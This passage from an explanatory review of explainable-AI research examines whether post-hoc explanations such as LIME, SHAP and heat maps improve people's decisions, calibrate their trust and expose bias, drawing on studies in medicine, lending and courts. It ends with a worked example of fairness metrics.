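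The reply is therefore strong for scans and free text, but it gives a lender or a parole board no reason to use a black box on a table of debts or prior arrests.

#### Explanations with a guarantee

Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can be informative about a complex model if it covers a whole region. The refused applicant's gradient of (0, 0) was useless on its own. Suppose the bank also guarantees that the gradient is (0, 0) for everyone within a distance of 1 from the applicant's debt of 2 and missed payments of 0.5. Then all those people must have the same score as the applicant, which is 1.

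A rule such as "we refuse everyone with a debt of 0.7 or more, whatever their missed payments" can serve the same purpose. If the tree can have unlimited depth, the rule must have no exceptions to be informative. A rule that holds for 99% of the people it covers is uninformative, because the exceptions could be anywhere among them.

Someone then has to verify the guarantee. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove bounds on how many decisions and explanations auditors need for a basic consistency check if they can collect nothing else. Checking is difficult when the region is small. If it contains one customer in a million, a random sample of 1,000 customers will almost certainly include nobody from it. The bank can examine its own model more directly, but the applicant then has to trust the bank.

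#### Finding faults

Post-hoc methods have a better record as tools for developers. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of machine, and concedes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to abandon post-hoc explanations as a way to earn users' trust, but in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* they also accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

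Günther and colleagues warn that their negative results apply to honest developers too, and that many uninformative explanations together are still uninformative. But a developer can use an explanation to decide what to test without treating it as evidence. If a saliency map highlights "portable", the developer can erase the word and measure whether the prediction changes. A set of maps that shows nothing suspicious still doesn't establish that the model is sound.

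### When each choice is defensible

An organisation can use its own data to measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a small decision tree, then trying an additive model and more complex ones, and measuring the gain in performance at each step. Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, while the weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule is easier to enforce because a regulator doesn't have to decide what counts as equally accurate.

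A readable model is the right choice for a table of meaningful features if it makes about as many mistakes as the best alternative. It also has to be readable in practice. A list of 200 short rules meets that condition only if the organisation can show each person the one rule that decided their case.

A black box is defensible if the organisation has seriously tried to build a readable model and the black box avoids enough wrong decisions to justify the loss of readability. The gain should hold on recent cases and for each affected group, not just on average. Explanations given to the people affected should come with a guarantee about similar cases that someone independent can check. For scans and documents, the organisation should use the black box to extract findings that a person can verify, then make the final decision with a readable rule where possible.

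An attribution without a guarantee is defensible as a lead for a developer, but much harder to defend as the only reason a bank gives for a refusal, because the bank and the applicant want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that other mechanisms can often serve the aims of explanation laws better in such cases. A bank can pick an attribution baseline that suits it, whereas a published scoring list has no baseline to pick.

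## Testing whether explanations improve the decisions people make

Even a faithful explanation may not change a loan officer's decisions. To find out whether it improves them, researchers need an experiment with people. The explanation's effect is hard to isolate because the officer also sees the model's score, which may change the decision on its own.

### Three groups

Suppose a bank randomly assigns loan officers to three groups and shows each group the same past applications. It uses only applications it approved, because nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A decision counts as correct if the officer approves a borrower who repaid or refuses one who defaulted. The percentages in this example are invented.

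| What the officers see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application | 70% |
| The application and the model's score | 78% |
| The application, the score and an attribution chart | 79% |

The score raised accuracy by 8 points and the chart added 1 more. Without the middle group, the bank would have seen only that officers with the chart did 9 points better than officers on their own, and could easily have credited the explanation with the whole gain. Comparing the first and last groups fairly tests the complete system, but does not isolate the chart's contribution.

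Readers of published results can also mistakenly credit explanations for improvements that may come from the model's advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants made diagnoses with a model's advice. One group also received information about the model's performance, another saw how much each feature contributed, and a third saw examples. Their average sensitivity, the share of sick patients they correctly identified, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a clinical rule instead of the model. The system helped, but people who learned only how well the model performs did about as well as people who saw an explanation of the case.

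A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read scans without Grad-CAM heat maps and then read the same scans with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but the design can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of seeing the scans a second time and of learning from a bright patch that the model had found something there.

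### The average effect

The best summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) In all of them, people had to classify cases, and Haag measured performance as the share of correct decisions.

A gain of 5 percentage points may be large in one task and trivial in another, depending on how much people's scores vary. Meta-analyses therefore use a *standardised difference*:

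(average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores.

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average. If loan officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means 5 points. The last two columns of the table translate Haag's results, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

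| Prediction plus explanation, compared with | Participants | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) | Gain in points | Chance that a random person with the explanation beats a random person without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 | 64% |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 | 53% |

Most of the gain evidently comes from the prediction. Subtracting one figure from the other won't give the prediction's exact benefit, because the two comparisons don't draw on exactly the same experiments.

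Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for faults such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Explanations added 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and only 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain from the whole system over no support showed no sign of such inflation, as it was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

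The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with prediction alone, the estimated effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of attributions differed significantly from zero, but this does not show that attributions work better, because the other two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a similar gain.

Explanations could also have large effects in a few tasks even if the average effect is near zero. Haag found that chance could not account for about half of the variation between results, and that most of this excess variation came from five unusual results. Removing them barely changed the average, which became 0.10. An organisation therefore has some reason to test its own explanations on its own task, but not to expect a large improvement.

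Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires many people, especially when the effect is small. By the usual formula, an experiment with separate groups needs about 60 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.52, and about 1,900 in each to detect a difference of 0.09. Few experiments with doctors have close to 1,900 people per group, so a non-significant result from one of them does not prove that the explanation had no effect.

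Whether such a small gain is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.09 means nine more correct decisions in every 1,000, which would matter to those nine people. But officers have to spend time reading every explanation, and the estimate from the best studies is nearer to five in 1,000 and may be zero.

### Brain scans and skin lesions

Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, because practice in one condition can affect the next. Many studies of doctors use this design, since specialists are hard to recruit and each can serve as their own comparison.

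Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. The surgeons had to decide from an MRI scan whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade of glioma, or a lower-grade one. For each of 25 scans, they gave their own judgement, then could revise it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heat map. Jin and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it best reflected the model's decision process in their tests. They did this to try to rule out an unfaithful explanation as the reason for a poor result.

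The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The model alone scored 88.0%. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not. Dividing each gain by the spread of the surgeons' scores gives standardised differences of about 0.65 and 0.11, close to Haag's averages.

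The heat maps had little effect on individual decisions. After seeing the prediction, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, always to agree with the model, and 36 of those changes were correct. After seeing the heat map, they changed only 13 more, nine correctly and four wrongly.

Average accuracy doesn't show what happened on the scans the model got wrong, which are the most informative because an explanation could add something there that the prediction can't. Of the 89 decisions on these scans, the surgeons got 39 wrong on their own, 47 after seeing the prediction, and 46 after seeing the heat map. Overall, the prediction misled them into eight more errors, and the heat map reversed only one.

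Interviews and written comments suggest why. Some surgeons used the maps to find features that are easy to miss, or to check the model when they disagreed with it. But the maps often highlighted only part of a tumour's edge, or areas outside the tumour, without showing what the model had found there. One surgeon wondered whether a bright region meant dead tissue at the tumour's centre, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted.

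Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have put the heat maps at a disadvantage. Surgeons saw each map only after they had committed to an answer twice, and they may have been reluctant to change it. Randomly assigning some surgeons to see the prediction and the map together would show how much the order matters.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) still uses these three stages. Clinicians choose an insulin dose alone, then with the model's dose, then with the dose and an explanation. As a control, in ten cases the third stage used a fake explanation, made by shuffling the features and their contributions, and nobody told the clinicians. If people do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanation can't be what helps them. A bank could do the same by giving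 some of its officers other applicants' charts, provided that the test uses only old cases.

Two experiments on skin cancer tested a different kind of explanation, which names the features dermatologists look for. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of these features, such as black dots near the edge of the lesion. The explanation lists the features in words and outlines them on the image. 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the explanation. The explanation raised their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

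In an experiment with 76 dermatologists, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) did find a significant gain, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The table compares the three studies. For the skin studies, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people classified correctly.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
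|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Skin lesions, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Skin lesions, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The gain of 2.8 points in 2025 amounts to one more correct diagnosis in about 36 images. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later result was better. Participants in 2025 only had to diagnose each image, whereas those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and trust every time. The later model was more accurate. It also showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the earlier one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, but the experiments can't show which did.

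The order of the conditions may also have affected the results. All participants in the 2025 study saw the predictions first and the explanations at least two weeks later, on the same 16 images. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, so participants were less likely to recall their earlier answers. But participants could still have become better at the task or more used to working with the model. A comparison group that saw only predictions both times would have shown how much people improve without explanations.

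### When the model is biased

Regulators often hope that explanations will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without a model, and their accuracy on these, 73.0%, was the baseline. In six more cases, all participants saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heat maps. The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The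 table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones. The heat maps reduced that harm by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A real benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would make up for less than two thirds of the loss.

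The faults were visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to recognise age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heat map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted relevant parts of the lung. Because pneumonia affects the lungs, the highlighted bones should have warned participants, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

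Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means as well as what it shows. Someone who doesn't know that the map is supposed to mark the evidence for a diagnosis may take highlighted bones for a quirk of the software. That reading has some basis, because Saporta and colleagues found networks making correct diagnoses while their maps highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. If maps are often misplaced even when the diagnosis is right, a misplaced map is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

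A hospital therefore can't rely on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model. It needs to look for the bias before doctors start using the model, for example by comparing its errors across age groups.

### Loan applications

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared explanations based on features, examples, rules and counterfactuals in a loan-approval experiment. Counterfactual explanations made participants more accurate and more willing to follow the model when it was right, although participants found them less understandable. Feature-based explanations, which include LIME and SHAP, did not improve accuracy.

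This does not contradict Haag's average of −0.02 for counterfactuals, because the confidence interval, from −0.26 to 0.21, is compatible with their helping in some tasks. Lending may be one of them. A counterfactual shows the officer how far the applicant is from the threshold, which an attribution doesn't show directly. The refused applicant with a debt of 2 would need to bring it below 0.2, so the case is not close. If another applicant would have qualified with a slightly smaller debt, the officer knows that the case is borderline and deserves a second look.

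The experiment also shows the risk of choosing explanations by asking users which are easiest to understand, since their answers would have counted against the only kind that improved accuracy.

### Why explanations help in some tasks

An explanation probably improves decisions only if it lets people check the model's answer with less work than finding the answer themselves. Suppose a model reads an applicant's payslips and reports an annual income of 84,000, and the explanation marks the line it took the figure from. The loan officer sees that the line says 48,000 and corrects the mistake in seconds. But if the explanation is an attribution of 0.75 to debt, the officer can't use it to check whether the applicant would default, even if it describes the model perfectly.

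Heat maps fall somewhere in between. They draw a doctor's attention to a region, which helps a doctor who had overlooked it and can recognise what is there, but not one who has already seen it and is unsure what it means, as the neurosurgeons often were.

Checking the answer is also different from checking the model's reasoning. The map of the skeleton showed that the model was using the wrong evidence, but not whether the patient had pneumonia, which an 80-year-old may well have. Participants who noticed the fault would have had to ignore the prediction and make the diagnosis unaided, which at best would have returned them to the baseline of 73.0%.

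Haag offers a related account, cognitive fit theory, in which people do better when the form of the information suits the mental work a task requires. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring how a system behaves but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which explanations of why the model made a prediction were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more demanding kinds of explanation. In an investment task, by contrast, similar explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information and sometimes made their decisions worse. The theory is consistent with these results, but it would also be consistent with many others, because researchers usually judge whether the information suited the task after seeing who did well. Haag could not test rival accounts because too few studies reported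 details such as the model's accuracy or the validity of the explanations.

Whether the explanation uses the expert's own concepts may also matter. Chanda and colleagues argued in 2024 that a heat map leaves the doctor to infer which feature the model used. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the bright area will assume that the model used it, although the model may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same place. With an explanation such as "black dots at the edge", the dermatologist can look for the dots and reject the explanation if they aren't there.

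Some wider evidence points the same way. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with both better results on objective measures and better opinions of the system. Attribution maps were associated mainly with better opinions. But Ud Din and colleagues consider this research methodologically fragile, and Haag's stricter comparison found no advantage for examples. Haag did not treat concept-based explanations as a separate type, so the evidence for them comes from a few experiments, including two on skin lesions that had conflicting results.

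Familiar concepts can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians agreed with 63% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw only the prediction and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The increase was not statistically significant, but agreement should have fallen if the explanation had helped them catch the model's errors.

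## Testing whether explanations produce trust that the model deserves

In the 2024 experiment, clinicians who saw explanations of the model's decisions about skin lesions trusted it more, but they diagnosed no better and rejected no more of its mistakes. Measuring only trust would have made the explanations look successful. To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers have to compare it with how well the model performs.

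### Attitudes, actions and what the model deserves

*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as approving a loan because the model recommends it. A loan officer who distrusts a model may still rely on it because the bank insists. Whether trust or reliance is deserved depends on how often the model is right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and the measures they used. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements such as "this model is accurate". Two common measures of reliance are how often people's final decisions match the model's and how often people change their minds after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

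Measuring appropriate reliance requires the right answer for each case and, ideally, the person's own decision before seeing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two shares:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

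Suppose a bank tests an attribution chart on 100 past applications with known outcomes. Officers first decide alone, then see the model's recommendation, with or without the chart, and decide again.

| First decision | Model | Applications | Correct in the end, no chart | Correct in the end, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
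| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 77 |

With the chart, the officers' average trust rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and their final decisions match the model's in 91 cases instead of 84. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 70%, but relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 30%. Overall, the officers rely on the model less appropriately than before. Of the 30 applications on which they first disagreed with it, they now get 17 right instead of 20.

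Final accuracy alone can hide this kind of change. An officer who always copied the model would get 80 decisions right, as many as the officers without the chart, but would have a relative self-reliance of zero.

An older measure of over-reliance counts how often people end up with the model's wrong answer. Here that happened 12 times without the chart and 17 times with it. In ten of those cases, the officer had already made the same mistake, so the model can't have caused it.

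Another approach is to measure *calibration*, or how closely a trust rating matches the model's performance. Someone who gives a model 90 out of 100 when it is right 70% of the time overtrusts it by 20 points. But average calibration doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who gives every prediction from that model a 70 is perfectly calibrated on average, even if they can't tell which predictions are wrong.

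### Wolves, huskies and snow

The paper that introduced LIME contains one of the best-known experiments on trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

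The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The students had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

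| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Success here meant less trust, because the classifier didn't deserve any. This is easy to forget when a supplier advertises that explanations increase trust.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment had no control group, and students who are asked the same question twice may grow suspicious even without seeing an explanation. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the results would have been the same if LIME made people doubt every classifier.

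Another experiment in the paper addresses the second weakness by having people choose between a better and a worse model. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The other was a version trained without many of the misleading words. This cleaned version was about 5 percentage points less accurate on newsgroup messages but nearly 12 points more accurate on religious and atheist websites, where its accuracy was 69.0%.

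For each version of the experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 online workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers saw explanations of up to six words for each of six documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did best when the explanations came from LIME and a program had selected documents that covered as many of the important words as possible.

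In a related test, workers marked words that the bad classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier did much better on the websites.

These results are good evidence that LIME can help people reject a model with an obvious fault. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A lender's model is more likely to go wrong by giving somewhat too much weight to a sensible feature, which wouldn't look strange in a list of important features.

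### The correlation across 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. This is weak on the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

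The studies' results also varied widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that chance explains only about a fifth of this variation. The remaining variation implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. The 90 studies covered methods as different as SHAP, integrated gradients and directly readable models, and most measured trust with questionnaires.

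In an experiment with two equal-sized groups, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.4. Haag estimated the effect of adding explanations on correct decisions at 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different studies, but it suggests that explanations change people's attitudes more easily than they improve their decisions. Clinicians' better opinions of systems with attribution maps fit this pattern. Ud Din and colleagues found it unclear how such maps affect *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine too readily.

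Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause and trust as the effect, but a correlation can't show which causes the other. In studies that asked people to rate both, those who already trusted a system may have rated its explanations more favorably. More fundamentally, the correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved trust. A study in which explanations persuaded people to trust a bad model would raise the average correlation, while the wolf experiment, in which LIME's explanations rightly reduced trust in a bad model, would lower it.

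### Charts of a biased loan model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how much people trusted a biased model. The model predicted income from age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and recommended loans based on that prediction. In a test, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning, each worked through seven loan scenarios with one kind of chart. Six scenarios showed a single applicant, and one showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different answers.

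The first part of the study compared six existing charts. After each scenario, participants answered questions about the model's decision and which features had contributed to it. They also rated their trust.

| Chart | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 | 51.4 |
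| Curves showing the effect of changing one feature | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People understood the LIME chart best, but the comparison tested the chart's layout, not LIME's calculations. To compare designs fairly, Kaufman and colleagues gave all the charts the same feature contributions, in SHAP's order. LIME's layout has bars, a table of values and a separate display of the model's probabilities. The questions also favoured charts that print each feature's contribution, which the curves, for example, were not meant to show.

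Participants who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias. When Kaufman and colleagues controlled for how biased people thought the model was, comprehension had no significant link with trust. The lower trust was a good result, as it was in the wolf example.

They then compared a bad model with a better one, which the wolf experiment had not done. The second model was constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger applicants, at nearly equal rates. The charts had the same design for both models, and participants trusted the fairer model more, by 0.44 standard deviations. But because everyone saw a chart, the experiment can't show how much the chart helped. Participants could have noticed the bias just from the man and woman with identical details.

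In a further experiment, Kaufman and colleagues kept the biased model and changed only the design of the chart. One version was as simple as possible, and the other added curves that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. People understood both versions about equally well, but those who saw the more complicated one perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations. A lender that asked customers which chart they trusted could therefore unintentionally choose one that hides a fault in the model.

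Trust ratings also depended heavily on self-interest. Participants trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. Their ratings were 1.26 standard deviations higher than everyone else's, a larger difference than any change to the charts produced. The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so some participants may have expected a good result because they already trusted the model. Still, if a bank surveys its customers' trust, the results may mostly reflect who got a loan.

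### Telling people what the model can't do

If explanations don't reliably bring trust into line with performance, an organisation could tell people about the model's limitations. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 418 British adults. The study was preregistered, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

Each participant judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. The display always included a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a heat map made with integrated gradients. Only the introduction differed between groups. One group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly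 rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the model's answer a great deal.

Telling people about this weakness did not make them more sceptical. Their average trust in the individual predictions was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group that got no examples. The extra trust may have come from having more information of any sort rather than from the warning itself, because the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning did not differ significantly from the group that got the warning.

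Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the model's performance, and the warned group's calibration differed significantly from that of the group without examples on only three. People's ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They did not find out whether each prediction was right, so they had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration (the gap between people's trust ratings and the model's accuracy), compared with about 3% for the introductions. But much of that 31% arises because the model was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave every set the same rating. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the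 variation in the trust ratings themselves.

The study also raises doubts about what trust ratings measure. Participants separately rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. Participants also only rated the predictions and never had to act on them, so the results don't show whether the warning would have changed how much anyone relied on them.

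### Making people decide first

Some changes to how people work with a model seem to make their reliance on it more appropriate. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, second opinions helped, and so did *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Explanations based on features or examples had no effect on appropriate reliance. Each of these findings comes from only a few experiments.

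This is probably because people weigh the effort of checking the model against the consequences of being wrong. A feature chart doesn't change either very much, whereas an officer who has already written "approve" has to address the disagreement when the model's output is "refuse".

To calculate relative self-reliance, researchers need a first decision from each person, and asking for one is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments, 20 asked for it, so over-reliance could be worse than they suggest in a bank where officers see the score as soon as they open the file. Loan officers may also differ from the participants, who were novices in 20 of the experiments. Seven experiments used a simulated model instead of a real one.

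### Persuasive explanations

Explanations can be harmful when they make a system seem more reliable than it is. Software that reads emotions from faces is a good example, because people express emotions differently and the same expression can mean different things in different situations. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best systems have an accuracy of about 52% on natural photographs, with seven emotions to choose from.

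In one experiment, 280 people in seven groups looked at 28 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they named the emotion they saw and guessed which one a model would name. The model was right about half of the photographs. One group saw no explanations, and three saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or a saliency map. The other three saw explanations based on *facial action units*, which are visible muscle movements such as a raised brow or a wrinkled nose, shown as text, as outlines on the face, or as both.

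Nahulanthran and colleagues counted trust as appropriate if a participant expected the model to agree with them when it was right and to disagree when it was wrong. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps did no better than no explanation, but all three versions with facial action units did. A trust questionnaire at the end showed no significant difference between any of the groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

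However, the measure is generous. Suppose a face is sad and the model answers "fear". A participant who saw anger and expected the model to answer "disgust" would count as trusting it appropriately, despite being wrong about both the emotion and the model's answer.

The explanations also have a faithfulness problem, because they don't establish that the emotion network relied on the muscle movements they list. A second network names those movements, using the emotion network's internal features and emotion scores, so the explanations may have contained hints about the answer participants were trying to guess. Someone who reads "lips parted, brow raised" can confirm both in the photograph and become more confident that the person is afraid. But the explanation doesn't help anyone check the doubtful step, which is inferring the feeling from the face.

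An explanation of a court decision may persuade the person the decision harms. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

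On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after the general explanation and to 4.33 after the explanation of the recommendation.

A general explanation of how the AI works discouraged appeals almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation, even though it gives a litigant no reason to think that this particular ruling is correct. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits the results on appeals, since a court can make people feel respected whether or not it has decided their case correctly.

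The researchers see the results as a way to strengthen trust in the courts and their perceived legitimacy. Respectful treatment is valuable in itself, and fewer hopeless appeals would save litigants money and distress. But courts also find and correct their mistakes through appeals, and ResponseSource mentions no comparison between sound and faulty rulings. A simple test would give half of the participants a ruling with an error that the explanation makes visible, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else, and the other half the same ruling without the error. If the explanation produces deserved trust, it should discourage appeals only in the second group.

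## Testing whether explanations expose or reduce discrimination

People who expect explanations to reduce discrimination may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own test:

- Explanations reveal that a model is unfair.
- Explanations change how fair people think a model is.
- Explanations make the final decisions fairer.

An auditor may find a bias that loan officers overlook, and officers who do notice it may still follow the model.

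### Measuring the difference between groups

Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone who works part-time and approves everyone else. If 60 of 100 female applicants and 20 of 100 male applicants work part-time, the model approves 40% of the women and 80% of the men. Working hours act as a proxy for sex, even though sex is not an input to the model.

*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, means that the model approves the same share of each group:

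P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man).

Here the two rates differ by 40 percentage points, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.5. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact under American anti-discrimination guidelines.

*Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, also takes account of who would have repaid. The model has to approve the same share of women and men among those who would repay, and again among those who would default. Suppose the applicants divide like this:

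| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time, would repay | 45 | 15 |
| Part-time, would default | 15 | 5 |
| Full-time, would repay | 36 | 72 |
| Full-time, would default | 4 | 8 |

The model wrongly refuses 45 of the 81 women who would repay (56%) and 15 of the 87 men (17%). It also wrongly approves 21% of the women who would default and 62% of the men. By either measure it treats the groups unequally. Yet the lender could truthfully point out that 90% of the applicants it approves in each group repay.

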